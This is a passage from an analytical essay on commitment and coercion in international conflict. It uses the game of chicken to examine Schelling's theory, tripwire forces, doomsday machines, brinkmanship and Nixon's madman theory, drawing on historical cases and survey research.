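Schelling later applied his ideas to military confrontations, and critics found his history unconvincing. Lebow (2006), in *Reason Divorced from Reality*, argues that people recognise signals only in context, which depends on their history, culture and past experience of each other. In Lebow's view, Schelling took this context for granted, relying on microeconomics and a narrow American view of the Cold War. Lebow argues that this led Schelling to misrepresent the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Vietnam War, the two confrontations he used to justify his approach.

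Later research on Cuba supports part of this criticism. The first accounts, many by people close to President Kennedy, described an American victory won by skilful crisis management. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) explains that historians now describe a dangerous draw, reached after misconceptions and a last-minute compromise, and with good luck. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, used declassified records to show that on 27 October 1962 Kennedy privately offered a hedged promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The records don't settle what he would have done if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not retreated, so it is unclear whether Kennedy had bound himself to anything.

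Coercion failed in Vietnam. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) described how the United States applied a series of "pressures" from 1964 to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Ellsberg thought some officials might have been copying what they saw as successful coercion in 1962. The later bombing closely resembled the models of Schelling and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Lebow notes that in 1965, after hearing Schelling lecture, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein predicted that the bombing would fail.

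The best reply to Lebow is that the logic of binding oneself doesn't depend on these cases. A driver yields to a committed opponent only if crashing would be worse than yielding. If North Vietnam's leaders preferred enduring bombing to giving up the war in the South, they were not playing chicken, and the theory does not imply that they would yield. Schelling also warned in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that assuming rational behaviour might produce "a good approximation of reality or a caricature", and left it to later judgement which it was. In the 1956 essay he called commitment mainly an empirical question of who can make one, how, and whether the other side will understand it.

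This reply defends the theory but leaves it much less useful in a crisis. If a government learns only afterwards that its opponent preferred the crash, knowing how chicken works didn't help it choose a policy. The problem is smaller among allies, whose negotiations first interested Schelling. Fontaine points out that allies, unlike enemies, can expect each other to treat negotiation as normal.

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the missile crisis as a chicken game that unfolds over time, with brinkmanship on both sides. Their model allows for more of the uncertainty that Lebow says is missing, but a single crisis with a known outcome is a weak test of the model. Womack (2025), in *Contra Schelling*, objects to coercion as a policy, arguing that it was already problematic in the Cold War and is even less suited to a world of many interconnected and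 autonomous actors.

### Real weakness and arranged weakness

Some bargainers arrange to be unable to concede, as Schelling's buyer did with his bet and the union officials did by stirring up their own members. Others can't concede because of a weakness they did nothing to create. A government that can't collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive help that a more capable government would not. Putnam suggests that a Third World leader with a weak position at home should be able to drive a better bargain with foreign creditors than a more secure one.

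A real inability to concede is usually easier to believe than an arranged one. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate person. If the inability was arranged, the other side can ask who arranged it and whether that person could undo it. It may offer to buy out the bet, or demand that a negotiator get more room from the legislature before talks begin. It may also try to prevent the arrangement, or bind itself first.

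Yet people who have arranged their own weakness can choose when to use it, whereas a government that is too weak to make concessions may also be too weak to keep its side of a bargain. The two kinds of weakness can overlap. Schelling mentions officials who deliberately spend their annual budget early in the year to make their need for more money urgent, so the shortage is real by the time they ask for help.

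In a program game, the opponent reads only the program, so it makes no difference whether the designer left out the ability to swerve by accident or removed it on purpose. Always Straight wins against a responder in both cases. The program's history matters only if the opponent can act before the program is final, or can persuade someone to change it afterwards.

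## Burned bridges, tripwire forces and doomsday machines

A designer in a program game commits by submitting a program, while governments and armies must commit through ships, treaties, soldiers and warning systems. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) sorts these devices by whether they reduce a player's freedom of action, change its future payoffs or create a risk. The table lists automatic systems separately from other ways of reducing freedom of action because a false alarm can set them off.

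| What the device does | Example | What the opponent must see | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the option to retreat | Burned bridges | The way back is gone for good | The opponent can't retreat either, or finds out too late |
| Raises the cost of retreat | Tripwire troops, public pledges | Backing down would cost more than fighting | Someone waives the penalty, or fighting becomes costlier |
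| Hands the decision to a mechanism | Doomsday machine | The mechanism exists and nobody can stop it | A false alarm triggers it |
| Creates a risk that nobody fully controls | Brinkmanship | The risk is real and will last until the opponent retreats | The opponent doubts the risk, or the disaster happens |

### Removing the way back

An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy must either fight or withdraw. Slantchev analyses this as a game of chicken in which a crash costs each side 5 instead of 10. If neither side commits itself in advance, each escalates 20% of the time in the mixed equilibrium and expects a payoff of −0.2. A side that first burns its bridge in full view of the other gets 1. Cutting off retreat can also make one's own troops fight harder. Hernán Cortés beached his ships after landing in Mexico so that his soldiers, unable to retreat, would fight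 as hard as they could.

The enemy must also be able to retreat. Slantchev cites the Greek commander Xenophon, who observed that an opponent with an escape route will take it when the fighting gets hard. In the *Iliad*, the Trojans repeatedly try to burn the besieging Greeks' ships, which would have committed the Greeks to staying.

A government can sometimes get the same advantage without destroying anything, by leaving the other side to take the last step before disaster. Slantchev shows this with a simplified model of the Cuban missile crisis. If the United States bombs the missile sites, the Soviet Union fights, because fighting gives both sides −10 and accepting the humiliation would give it −15. If the United States blockades Cuba instead, the Soviet Union has to decide whether to run the blockade. It knows that the Americans would fight if it did, because they too prefer −10 to −15.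 So it holds back and gets −2, and the United States gets 2. The blockade alone did not end the real crisis, since Kennedy also made his private offer about the missiles in Turkey.

### Raising the cost of retreat

A player can also keep the option to retreat but attach a penalty to using it. Ancient Greek cities swore oaths to one another, and during the Peloponnesian Wars they exchanged hostages, whom the other side could kill if a city broke the peace. The introduction to *Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) treats these as early versions of what modern governments are supposed to do with treaties, public promises and troops abroad.

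In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between *tying hands* and *sinking costs*. A government ties its hands by arranging to be penalised if it backs down, for example by making a promise that voters will punish it for breaking. It sinks costs by spending money at the outset that it can't recover whatever it does next, for example by mobilising an army.

Forfeits and burned money work differently in chicken. Suppose Bob will go straight unless he becomes convinced that Alice won't swerve. If she posts a forfeit above 9 that she loses by swerving, going straight becomes her best move. If she burns money instead, she loses it whichever way she steers, so her best move stays the same and Bob can only learn what kind of driver she is. An ordinary driver would pay up to 2 to make Bob swerve, the difference between yielding at −1 and winning at 1. A driver who would rather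 crash than yield would pay up to 11, the difference between −10 and 1. If Alice publicly burns 5, Bob can infer that she would rather crash than yield.

Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands when they can, even though it makes war more likely. A forfeit costs Alice nothing if Bob yields, whereas she pays a sunk cost even when she wins. But if Bob doesn't yield, the forfeit commits her to a crash, whereas she could still swerve if she had only paid a sunk cost.

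A penalty works only if the opponent expects someone to impose it. In 1938, France found excuses not to honor its treaty with Czechoslovakia. American alliance treaties since 1945 contain deliberate loopholes. For example, they limit the territory covered and let each member decide how much help to give. Surveys suggest that a president who explains a retreat well can avoid much of the public disapproval.

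### Troops whose deaths would compel a response

A *tripwire force* is a body of troops too small to stop or seriously slow an attack. Schelling gave the classic account in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he asked what 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." The idea is that once the soldiers have died, their government can't back down without great damage to its reputation and its standing at home.

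Slantchev also describes such troops as a defense against *salami tactics*, in which an attacker gets around a threat by taking a series of steps that are each too small to trigger a response. For example, the Soviet Union might send military advisers to East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to calm a border incident, and then close the road to West Berlin. Troops in the way act like plate glass, because an attacker has to break through them openly and in strength.

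In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) doubt that small forces deter attacks, arguing that soldiers' deaths often fail to produce a demand for war. In October 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The United States eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing peacekeepers there in 1983 and 1993.

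They also argue that an attacker may strike even if it expects the deaths to cause outrage, because it hopes to finish before reinforcements arrive. A quick conquest can give it better defensive positions and increase the other side's losses in a counter-attack. In chicken, this is like making the crash worse for the other driver. If Alice expects −15 from a crash instead of −10, a forfeit of 10 no longer commits her, because she now needs one above 14.

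Their main evidence comes from Korea. When the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined, partly because of the American troops. By September the North Koreans put the number of Americans at between 500 and 2,400. In April 1950 Stalin approved the invasion after Kim assured him that it would take only days. The few Americans left in the country failed to deter the attack, even though the United States did go to war in response, as a tripwire is supposed to promise.

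Much else changed between the two decisions, including the first Soviet nuclear test and the Communist victory in China. Reiter and Poast accept that the troop withdrawal wasn't necessary and sufficient for the war. Their documents strongly support the narrower claim that Stalin cared how many American troops were there and how fast more could come. A rival explanation is that Stalin was encouraged by Secretary of State Dean Acheson's January 1950 speech, which seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. But Soviet and Chinese officials privately described the speech as a smokescreen, and Stalin went on worrying about intervention after it.

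West Berlin, the usual example of a tripwire that worked, is weaker evidence than it appears. As many as 12,000 Western troops held a city they couldn't defend, and nobody attacked it. But Reiter and Poast report, drawing on Soviet-bloc archives, that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later intended to invade, and that officials didn't discuss an invasion even as a contingency. The lack of an attack therefore doesn't prove that the garrison deterred one. The garrison may still have had an effect, because a threat that everyone believed would also leave officials with no reason to plan an invasion.

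Reiter and Poast's third case, Belgium in 1914, concerns larger forces. German war plans depended on crossing the country quickly, and Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised them, wrote in 1912 that this would be very difficult if the English army was present. Reiter and Poast conclude that a substantial British force there in peacetime would have deterred Germany. Britain sent no troops before the war, so the case can't show how Germany would have treated a small force. Slack is more favourable to small forces, arguing in a 2018 dissertation that they can deter conventional wars under some conditions and that scholars underestimate their political power.

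### Would the public demand war?

Survey experiments can test one part of the tripwire argument, the public's reaction. Ward and Musgrave (2018), in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, gave 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios and measured how each changed support for American intervention.

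| Feature of the scenario | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the victim country, against none | about +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of American troops, against none | about +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | about +5 points |
| Probable failure, against almost certain success | about −15 points |
| Over 10,000 American casualties expected, against several hundred | about −17 points |

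The participants cared far more about whether the war would go well than about whether American troops were already there. This fits Reiter and Poast's argument, because a force large enough to improve the odds of winning could raise support much more than a symbolic one. But the scenarios didn't include attacks on the American troops, and the tripwire argument depends on those troops being killed.

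*Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward 2021) filled this gap with two experiments on attacks against troops stationed abroad. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the increase seemed to reflect a desire for revenge more than concern for the country's reputation. Other surveys have found that deaths make retreat more politically damaging for a leader who has already made a threat. In one by Michael Tomz, Americans read about a president who threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly when the story said that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting.

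A hypothetical story may move people less than real deaths would, and a government may fight for reasons other than public opinion. Still, a three-point increase in public support can't force a president into a war, and an attacker who knew these results would have little reason to think otherwise.

In January 2026 European governments tried something like a tripwire against an ally, the United States. Seven of them began sending troops to Greenland for a Danish-led exercise while President Trump was threatening to annex the island (Vinjamuri, 2026, *In Greenland, European Allies Push Back Against Trump's Pressure Campaign*). According to TWZ's *First Contingent Of European Troops Operating Outside Of NATO Have Arrived* (2026), Norway at first sent two officers, Sweden three and Britain one, to prepare for larger exercises meant mainly as a signal to Washington.

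AP's *NATO Launches Arctic Sentry Military Effort* (2026) reported that Trump responded by threatening tariffs on the countries taking part. A tripwire doesn't protect against tariffs, because a country can impose them without killing any soldiers. On 22 January the allies agreed to a NATO mission in the Arctic to defuse the dispute, but PISM's *NATO Launches the Arctic Sentry Mission* (2026) warned that the United States might keep trying to gain control of Greenland. As with Berlin, nobody can tell how much the soldiers mattered without knowing whether an attack was ever likely.

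### Handing the decision to a mechanism

A government and its enemies may both doubt that it would retaliate, and it could remove the doubt by letting a machine do so. Around 1960 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit with the *doomsday machine*, an imaginary device that would destroy human life if an enemy attacked. Kahn argued against building one. Stanley Kubrick, with Schelling as an adviser, put one in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). In the film, the Soviet Union has built the machine but hasn't told the Americans, so it can't deter them.

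Even a machine that the enemy knows about can go off by mistake. Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack will sometimes react to something harmless, like a satellite falling into the atmosphere. If Alice's machine otherwise makes Bob swerve every time, a false alarm is as bad for her as a commitment he fails to notice, so the thresholds for unreliable detection also apply here. If the disaster is 1,000 times as bad as losing face, the machine must be more than 99.9% safe to leave her better off than the mixed equilibrium would.

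The United States built its bomber force to avoid this kind of error. During the tensest years of the Cold War, it kept many of its bombers in the air, ready to head for Soviet targets in a crisis. Under the *fail-safe* rule, they flew to waiting points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a breakdown in communications would not have started an attack.

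Khrushchev claimed that the Soviet Union had the opposite arrangement, telling Americans that its rockets would fly automatically in a military confrontation over Berlin. Such a claim is only an announcement unless the other side can check the mechanism. Reiter and Poast show that Khrushchev privately wanted to avoid a confrontation over Berlin.

The Soviet Union later built a system known as Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand", which people often describe as a computer able to launch a nuclear war by itself. Reiter concludes that it gave computers no such ability, and finds that no state since 1945 has tried to make its threats more credible by letting a computer start a war.

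### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's phrase for brinkmanship was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war may still be able to create a situation that could get out of hand, for example by moving forces close to the enemy's. The enemy then has to decide whether to stay in that situation.

Suppose Alice creates such a risk in chicken and Bob decides whether to stand firm. If he does, they crash with probability *r*, and otherwise Alice gives way and he wins. Standing firm is worth (1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−10) = 1 − 11*r* to him, and yielding is worth −1, so he prefers to yield when *r* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. At a risk of 10% he expects −0.1 from standing firm, and at 30% he expects −2.3.

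The risk needed to make Bob yield falls as the crash gets worse. If a crash is *X* times as bad as losing face, Bob yields when *r* is above 2/(*X* + 1), which is about 0.2% when *X* is 1,000. In theory, nuclear brinkmanship could therefore work at risks too small for anyone to measure.

A partial risk of a crash is easier to threaten than a certain one because Alice loses less if Bob stands firm. A certain crash would leave her 9 worse off than yielding, while a 20% risk would leave her 1.8 worse off on average. The 20% risk still frightens an ordinary Bob into yielding, so she gains the same 2 as she would from threatening a certain crash. Bob may be obstinate and never yield, and the table shows how large the chance of that can be before Alice does better to yield at once.

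| Risk of a crash if Bob stands firm | Does an ordinary Bob yield? | Alice's expected loss against an obstinate Bob, compared with yielding | Threat pays if the chance of obstinacy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 0.9 | Never pays |
| 20% | Yes | 1.8 | 53% |
| 50% | Yes | 4.5 | 31% |
| 100% | Yes | 9 | 18% |

Alice does best with a risk just large enough to make an ordinary opponent back down. A larger risk adds to her losses against an obstinate opponent and gains her nothing.

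The advantage of threatening a partial risk of war instead of certain war depends heavily on the payoffs. In Slantchev's example, a defender would threaten certain war if the chance of facing a tough challenger was below 80%. Threatening a partial risk raises that limit only to about 83%. In that game, a weak challenger gives way only if the risk of war is above 80%, and war is only slightly worse for the defender than capitulating. In chicken, by contrast, an 18% risk is enough to make the other driver yield, and a crash is much worse than yielding.

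Alice still has to persuade Bob that she won't end the danger herself. Slantchev illustrates this with a modified game of chess. Both players pay a large fine if one has moved a queen across the middle of the board and the other has moved a knight across. Nobody would choose to make the move that triggers the fine, so whoever crosses first keeps the other out. Now suppose a referee rolls a die after every move while both pieces are across, and the players pay only if it shows a six. A player can then answer the queen with the knight and wait for the opponent to back down. The player can also block the knight's way back, so that only the opponent can end the risk.

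With the payoffs of chicken, one roll isn't enough to make Bob retreat. The risk is one-sixth, so standing firm is worth −0.83 to him, which is better than yielding. If he expects two rolls, the risk is about 31% and standing firm is worth −2.4, which is worse than yielding. Whether he retreats therefore depends on how long he expects Alice to stay. If each expects the other to leave after one roll, both stay, and they may keep rolling until a six comes up.

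### Whether governments bind themselves at all

Reiter argues that states avoid tying their hands, although political scientists have accepted the theory of tied hands as a description of what states do. A war in the wrong circumstances would be so damaging that leaders prefer to keep the freedom to stay out of it. They are more willing to sink costs, because doing so leaves them that freedom.

Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 has flexible wording, that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy didn't send small forces to Europe to tie their own hands, and that inadvertent wars almost never happen. Reiter also searched two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states and found no case in which brinkmanship succeeded, with the partial exception of Cuba. Reiter's July 2025 post about *Untied Hands* extends the argument to recent conflicts, including Iran's fighting with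 Israel and the United States, in which Iran struck an American base that it knew had missile defences and avoided more dangerous attacks on American warships.

The absence of accidental wars is weaker evidence against the theory of brinkmanship than it seems. If each of fifty crises carried a 0.2% risk of disaster, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. Yet that risk would be enough to make a rational opponent yield if a crash were 1,000 times as bad as losing face. The failure to find cases of successful brinkmanship is stronger evidence, because it suggests that opponents rarely gave way because of the risks, even if the risks were real.

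Reiter argues that states avoid some devices for tying their hands because the devices would work, leaving a government unable to stay out of a war it didn't want. Chicken gives a similar reason for caution, since binding oneself helps only if the other side is very likely to notice and can still yield. A government that doesn't commit itself is in the position of a responder, which a committed opponent could exploit. If Reiter is right, such opponents are rare because they too fear being dragged into a war they don't want.

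## Seeming irrational on purpose: the madman theory

A leader who wants to remain free to retreat can instead try to change what the opponent believes. A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be a disaster for the side making it. It becomes easier to believe if the leader might not weigh consequences as most people do. According to the *madman theory*, a sane leader can therefore gain by seeming irrational. A leader who is only pretending can still back down, unlike a government that has built a machine to retaliate automatically.

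### How little madness it takes

Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability *m* that Alice is mad and will go straight whatever he does. If he expects a sane Alice to swerve, the calculation is the same as for the mixed equilibrium. Going straight is worth 1 − 11*m* to him and swerving is worth −*m*, so swerving is better when *m* exceeds 0.1. If a sane Alice might go straight too, Bob has even more reason to swerve.

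Above that threshold, Bob swerves no matter what he thinks a sane Alice would do. A sane Alice can work this out, so she goes straight and gets 1. Bob may be almost 90% sure that she is sane, and may suspect that she is exploiting his doubt, but he still does better by swerving. Below the threshold, all the equilibria of chicken remain, including the one in which a sane Alice swerves.

With a crash *X* times as bad as losing face, the threshold falls to 1/*X*, or 0.1% when *X* is 1,000.

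Alice loses this advantage if Bob has a similar reputation. Suppose each thinks the other is 20% likely to be mad. A sane driver then swerves and expects a payoff of −0.2, worse than the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium. If their beliefs are accurate, they crash 4% of the time, when both are mad.

### Blackmail and the uses of madness

Daniel Ellsberg, then a research fellow at Harvard, developed the idea in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the printed text of one lecture, analyses a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways to make it plausible: make a binding commitment, post a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, which he thought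 Hitler had done by being irrational.

A second lecture, *The Political Uses of Madness*, distinguished two ways of seeming mad, which McManus (2019) describes in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. One way is to be unpredictable, so that the opponent thinks the threatener is "at least 1% likely to do anything". In chicken, a 1% chance of going straight is enough to make the opponent swerve if a crash is more than 100 times as bad as losing face. The other way is to be perfectly consistent but have strange goals, for example by not caring about the costs of war. An opponent who is sure of those goals can be almost certain that the threatener will go straight.

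Ellsberg illustrated the theory with the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reported his argument that the outcome depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats and on British prime minister Neville Chamberlain's reluctance to honour Allied treaties. Ellsberg later told McManus that he meant the theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to American leaders.

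Kahn applied the idea to chicken in *On Escalation* (1965). He imagined a driver who arrives visibly drunk, wears very dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window. The drink and the glasses suggest that the driver can't judge the danger, and the missing wheel shows that he can't swerve. Kahn pointed out that the driver has a problem if his opponent isn't watching or does the same thing.

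### Nixon's threats to North Vietnam

President Richard Nixon gave the theory its name. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that no one could control his anger about communism and that he had "his hand on the nuclear button". Ellsberg doubted that his own lectures had influenced Nixon.

Burr and Kimball (2015) trace Nixon's confidence to the Korean War, when he was vice president. President Dwight Eisenhower believed that nuclear warnings, passed to China through the Indian prime minister in 1953, had been decisive in ending the war. When State Department officials looked for evidence in 1965, they found only messages that someone could conceivably have read as nuclear warnings. Burr and Kimball conclude that the warnings were probably not critical.

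In 1969 Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, repeatedly threatened North Vietnam. The navy practised laying mines to make Hanoi expect a blockade of its main port. In July Nixon sent a warning through a French intermediary that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" unless the peace talks had succeeded by 1 November. Kissinger's staff prepared a plan to mine and bomb the North, and one version included nuclear strikes on mountain passes into Laos.

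Nixon cancelled the operation in October. He worried about the reaction of antiwar demonstrators, who had planned large protests for that month and the next. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, also warned him that under the military's version, the US could lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without a decisive result.

Letting the deadline pass was evidence that Nixon was sane. Suppose North Vietnam's leaders had thought there was a 20% chance that he was a madman who would attack on 1 November whatever the consequences. When he didn't attack, that probability should have fallen to zero. A sane leader can back down, but doing so destroys the reputation that made the threat work.

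### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Instead of attacking, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert from 13 to 30 October. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, describe how bombers stood ready on the ground, missile submarines put to sea and ships watched Soviet vessels bound for North Vietnam. In the last days, bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over eastern Alaska. Burr and Kimball argue that Nixon hoped to worry Soviet leaders into pressing North Vietnam for concessions.

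But the White House also wanted to avoid a confrontation. General Earle Wheeler's *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969) summarised the limits as "discernible to the Soviets but not threatening". The State Department's published notes to the memorandum quote Kissinger's estimates of the chance of success. On 20 October he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that it was 30%, and eighty minutes later he told his mentor, Fritz Kraemer, that it was 10%.

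The alert seems to have achieved nothing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting scheduled for the same day, Laird's staff were still asking whether the Soviet Union or North Vietnam had noticed it. A week later, in *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), the CIA found only one activity that seemed clearly related to the alert, and even that might have been a response to a local exercise or to tension in the Middle East. There was no general alert in the Soviet Union, and nothing in the Soviet press or in diplomatic contacts. Burr and Kimball found no change in Soviet policy on Vietnam or in Hanoi's position at the talks.

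This is a weak test of the theory, because Nixon's aides designed the alert to avoid alarming anyone. Historians also disagree about its aim. FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with access to the classified record could find no definitive explanation. Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. Wheeler complained afterwards that he couldn't measure the operation's success because nobody had told him its objectives. Haldeman's diary supports the Vietnam explanation. On 17 October he recorded Kissinger saying that the signals were meant "to try to jar" the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

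The alert created real risks. The Pentagon had already scheduled a worldwide exercise in which commanders would send messages about using nuclear weapons. A defence intelligence official warned that Soviet listeners might connect those messages with the actual movements of American forces, so Laird cut the exercise back to the Washington area. Sagan and Suri (2003) conclude in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that the operation was ineffective and dangerous.

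They also found that officers and officials resisted some of Nixon's orders, ignored others and carried out others more vigorously than he had intended. So an opponent also has to consider the people around a leader. If Bob thinks Alice is 15% likely to give a mad order, but that her officials would carry it out only half the time, he puts the chance of a crash at 7.5% and no longer has to yield.

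### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus argues that whether madness helps a leader depends on which kind the opponent perceives. The leader may pursue extreme preferences rationally, or may sometimes act without weighing the consequences, for example in anger. Either kind of madness may be limited to certain issues or provocations, or be part of the leader's whole character. The table shows McManus's prediction for each combination and the leader chosen to illustrate it.

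| Opponents' view of the leader | Mad about certain issues or when provoked | Mad in every situation |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with extreme preferences | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) |
| Sometimes ignores consequences | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan) |

Extreme preferences about a single issue help most because they make the threat nearly certain. A leader with a 5% chance of losing control frightens only opponents for whom a crash is more than 20 times as bad as losing face. But if a leader is sure to prefer a crash to yielding, any opponent who doesn't also prefer a crash will back down.

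At Munich, Hitler gained the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where most people were ethnic Germans. In September 1938 Chamberlain wrote privately that Hitler was "half mad", but after meeting him he told the cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus concludes that British officials thought Hitler was rational but had extreme preferences about uniting Germans. They gave way partly because they believed, or at least hoped, that he would want nothing else. A wish to unite Germans could not explain Germany's occupation of Prague in March 1939, and Britain soon promised to defend Poland.

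McManus warns that other factors, such as the opponents' resolve, also affected these crises. The Sudetenland case is poor evidence that pretending works, because Hitler really was willing to go to war.

### Why yielding may not buy safety

The main objection to the madman theory is that a threat has to include a promise. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" deters people only if they believe they will be safe if they stop. A leader who may attack for no reason can't offer that assurance, so the opponent gains less by complying.

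Suppose that a mad Alice may steer into Bob's path and hit him even if he swerves, and let *h* be the chance that she does. If a sane Alice swerves, then swerving is worth −*m*(1 + 9*h*) to Bob, and going straight is still worth 1 − 11*m*. He has to yield only if *m* is above 1/(10 − 9*h*).

| Chance that a mad Alice hits Bob even if he swerves | Bob must yield if m is above | If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face |
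|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 53% | 1% |
| 100% | Never | Never |

In the last row, Alice's reputation no longer forces Bob to yield unless he is certain she is mad. If she is mad, they crash whatever he does, so his choice matters only if she is sane. In that case, he does better by going straight if she swerves. This is the extreme case of McManus's point that when a leader's attacks depend on mood, complying with the leader's demands does little to prevent an attack.

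Yielding to a leader with extreme preferences about everything may prevent a war today, but the leader will return with new demands. If Bob loses 1 with each concession and 10 in a crash, eleven concessions are worse than a crash. If he expects that many demands, he does better to fight at the start, especially if each concession makes his opponent stronger. Kydd and McManus built a formal model in which a state can still attack after the other side has met its demand. They found that a state that loses less from war can have more difficulty getting its way peacefully, because the other side fears what it will do next.

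The objection doesn't apply when the madness has a known limit, as the British hoped Hitler's did, and, as the table shows, it matters less when a crash would be catastrophic. If a mad leader would attack a compliant opponent 90% of the time, a 1% chance of madness is still enough to make the opponent yield when a crash is 1,000 times as bad as losing face. An opponent may also comply to gain time, even if war seems inevitable. But leaders can't easily control how far a reputation for madness spreads, because acting wildly over one issue gives other governments a reason to expect the same over the next.

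### Evidence from reputations and surveys

McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) tests the theory statistically across many leaders. McManus measured each leader's reputation by searching news reports for words associated with madness. The *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"* explains that McManus adjusted the counts for the amount of coverage each leader would normally receive. The study examined whether other states started disputes with the leader's country and whether states the leader had challenged responded in kind.

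The study found that perceived madness made deterrence less effective in general. In crises it was sometimes harmful too, though it could help under certain conditions. McManus attributes the harm to the difficulty of making a believable promise of peace. The abstract of a talk under the same title, *Crazy Like a Fox?*, adds that this difficulty is greatest for leaders with very strong reputations for madness. An earlier version had similar results, and McManus (2017) concluded from it that leaders don't often use such a reputation to great advantage. McManus's correction to *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019) fixed a coding error in a variable measuring one side's share of capabilities. It changed the results of all the main regressions, but few of the conclusions.

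These findings can't fully separate cause from effect. Journalists may call leaders mad because those leaders get into many conflicts, which is partly why McManus used matching to compare similar cases. News reports may also differ from what an opposing government privately thinks. And if a leader's reputation makes an opponent give way before any dispute begins, that success may never appear in the data.

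Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides which participants read about a mad leader. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five and found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries, which is clearer support for the theory than most earlier research had found. Laboratory studies of negotiation, which McManus also reviews, found that people who show anger or change mood unpredictably can win larger concessions. But laboratory negotiators don't have to fear an attack after they agree, so reassurance matters much less there than between states.

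Leaders may also fail to convince anyone that they are mad. Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose work McManus cites, found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders all failed to persuade their opponents that they would carry out their nuclear threats. A sane leader loses very little by staging an outburst, so it gives an opponent little reason to believe the leader is mad.

### Costs at home and with allies

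Schwartz's experiments also found that being seen as mad significantly hurt leaders at home, which may cancel out the gains abroad. The public behaviour that frightens an adversary can also frighten voters.

Nixon dealt with this by keeping the alert secret. The Pentagon planned it so that Soviet intelligence would notice but the American public and the allies would not. The secrecy protected him from criticism, but it also weakened the threat, because he could call off the alert without political damage.

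Allies depend on a leader's promises even more than adversaries do. An adversary only needs to believe that the leader will hold back if it complies, while an ally needs to believe that the leader will risk a war on its behalf. If the leader's decisions depend on mood, the ally has a reason to find other ways to protect itself. The research on reputations and the survey experiments concentrate on adversaries and voters, so they provide little evidence of how much unpredictability weakens alliances.

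### Unpredictability in current politics

Donald Trump has praised unpredictability for years. He told the *New York Times* in 2016 that the United States needed more of it. In 2019 he noted that critics had called his approach to North Korea crazy, and he claimed that it had brought the country to the negotiating table. McManus considers it unclear how much of Trump's behaviour is strategic and how much is spontaneous. Opponents respond to what they believe about a leader, which makes this distinction less important.

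Commentators have revived the theory to explain American policy during the 2026 war with Iran. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) argues that Trump may be doing openly and regularly what Nixon did selectively and in secret. Open use is easier to notice, but an opponent who has read that the madness is a strategy has less reason to believe in it. Each threat Trump drops should lower the opponent's estimate of *m* further.

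The sociologist Thomas Reifer raised the problem of reassurance that spring in comments to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War*. He thought Iran was unlikely to accept Trump's terms, or even negotiate, if it believed that talks would again be a pretext for further attacks. This is a commentator's judgement, not a finding from Iranian records. If he is right, more frightening threats would not have helped, because Iran already thought an attack was likely and doubted that complying would prevent it.

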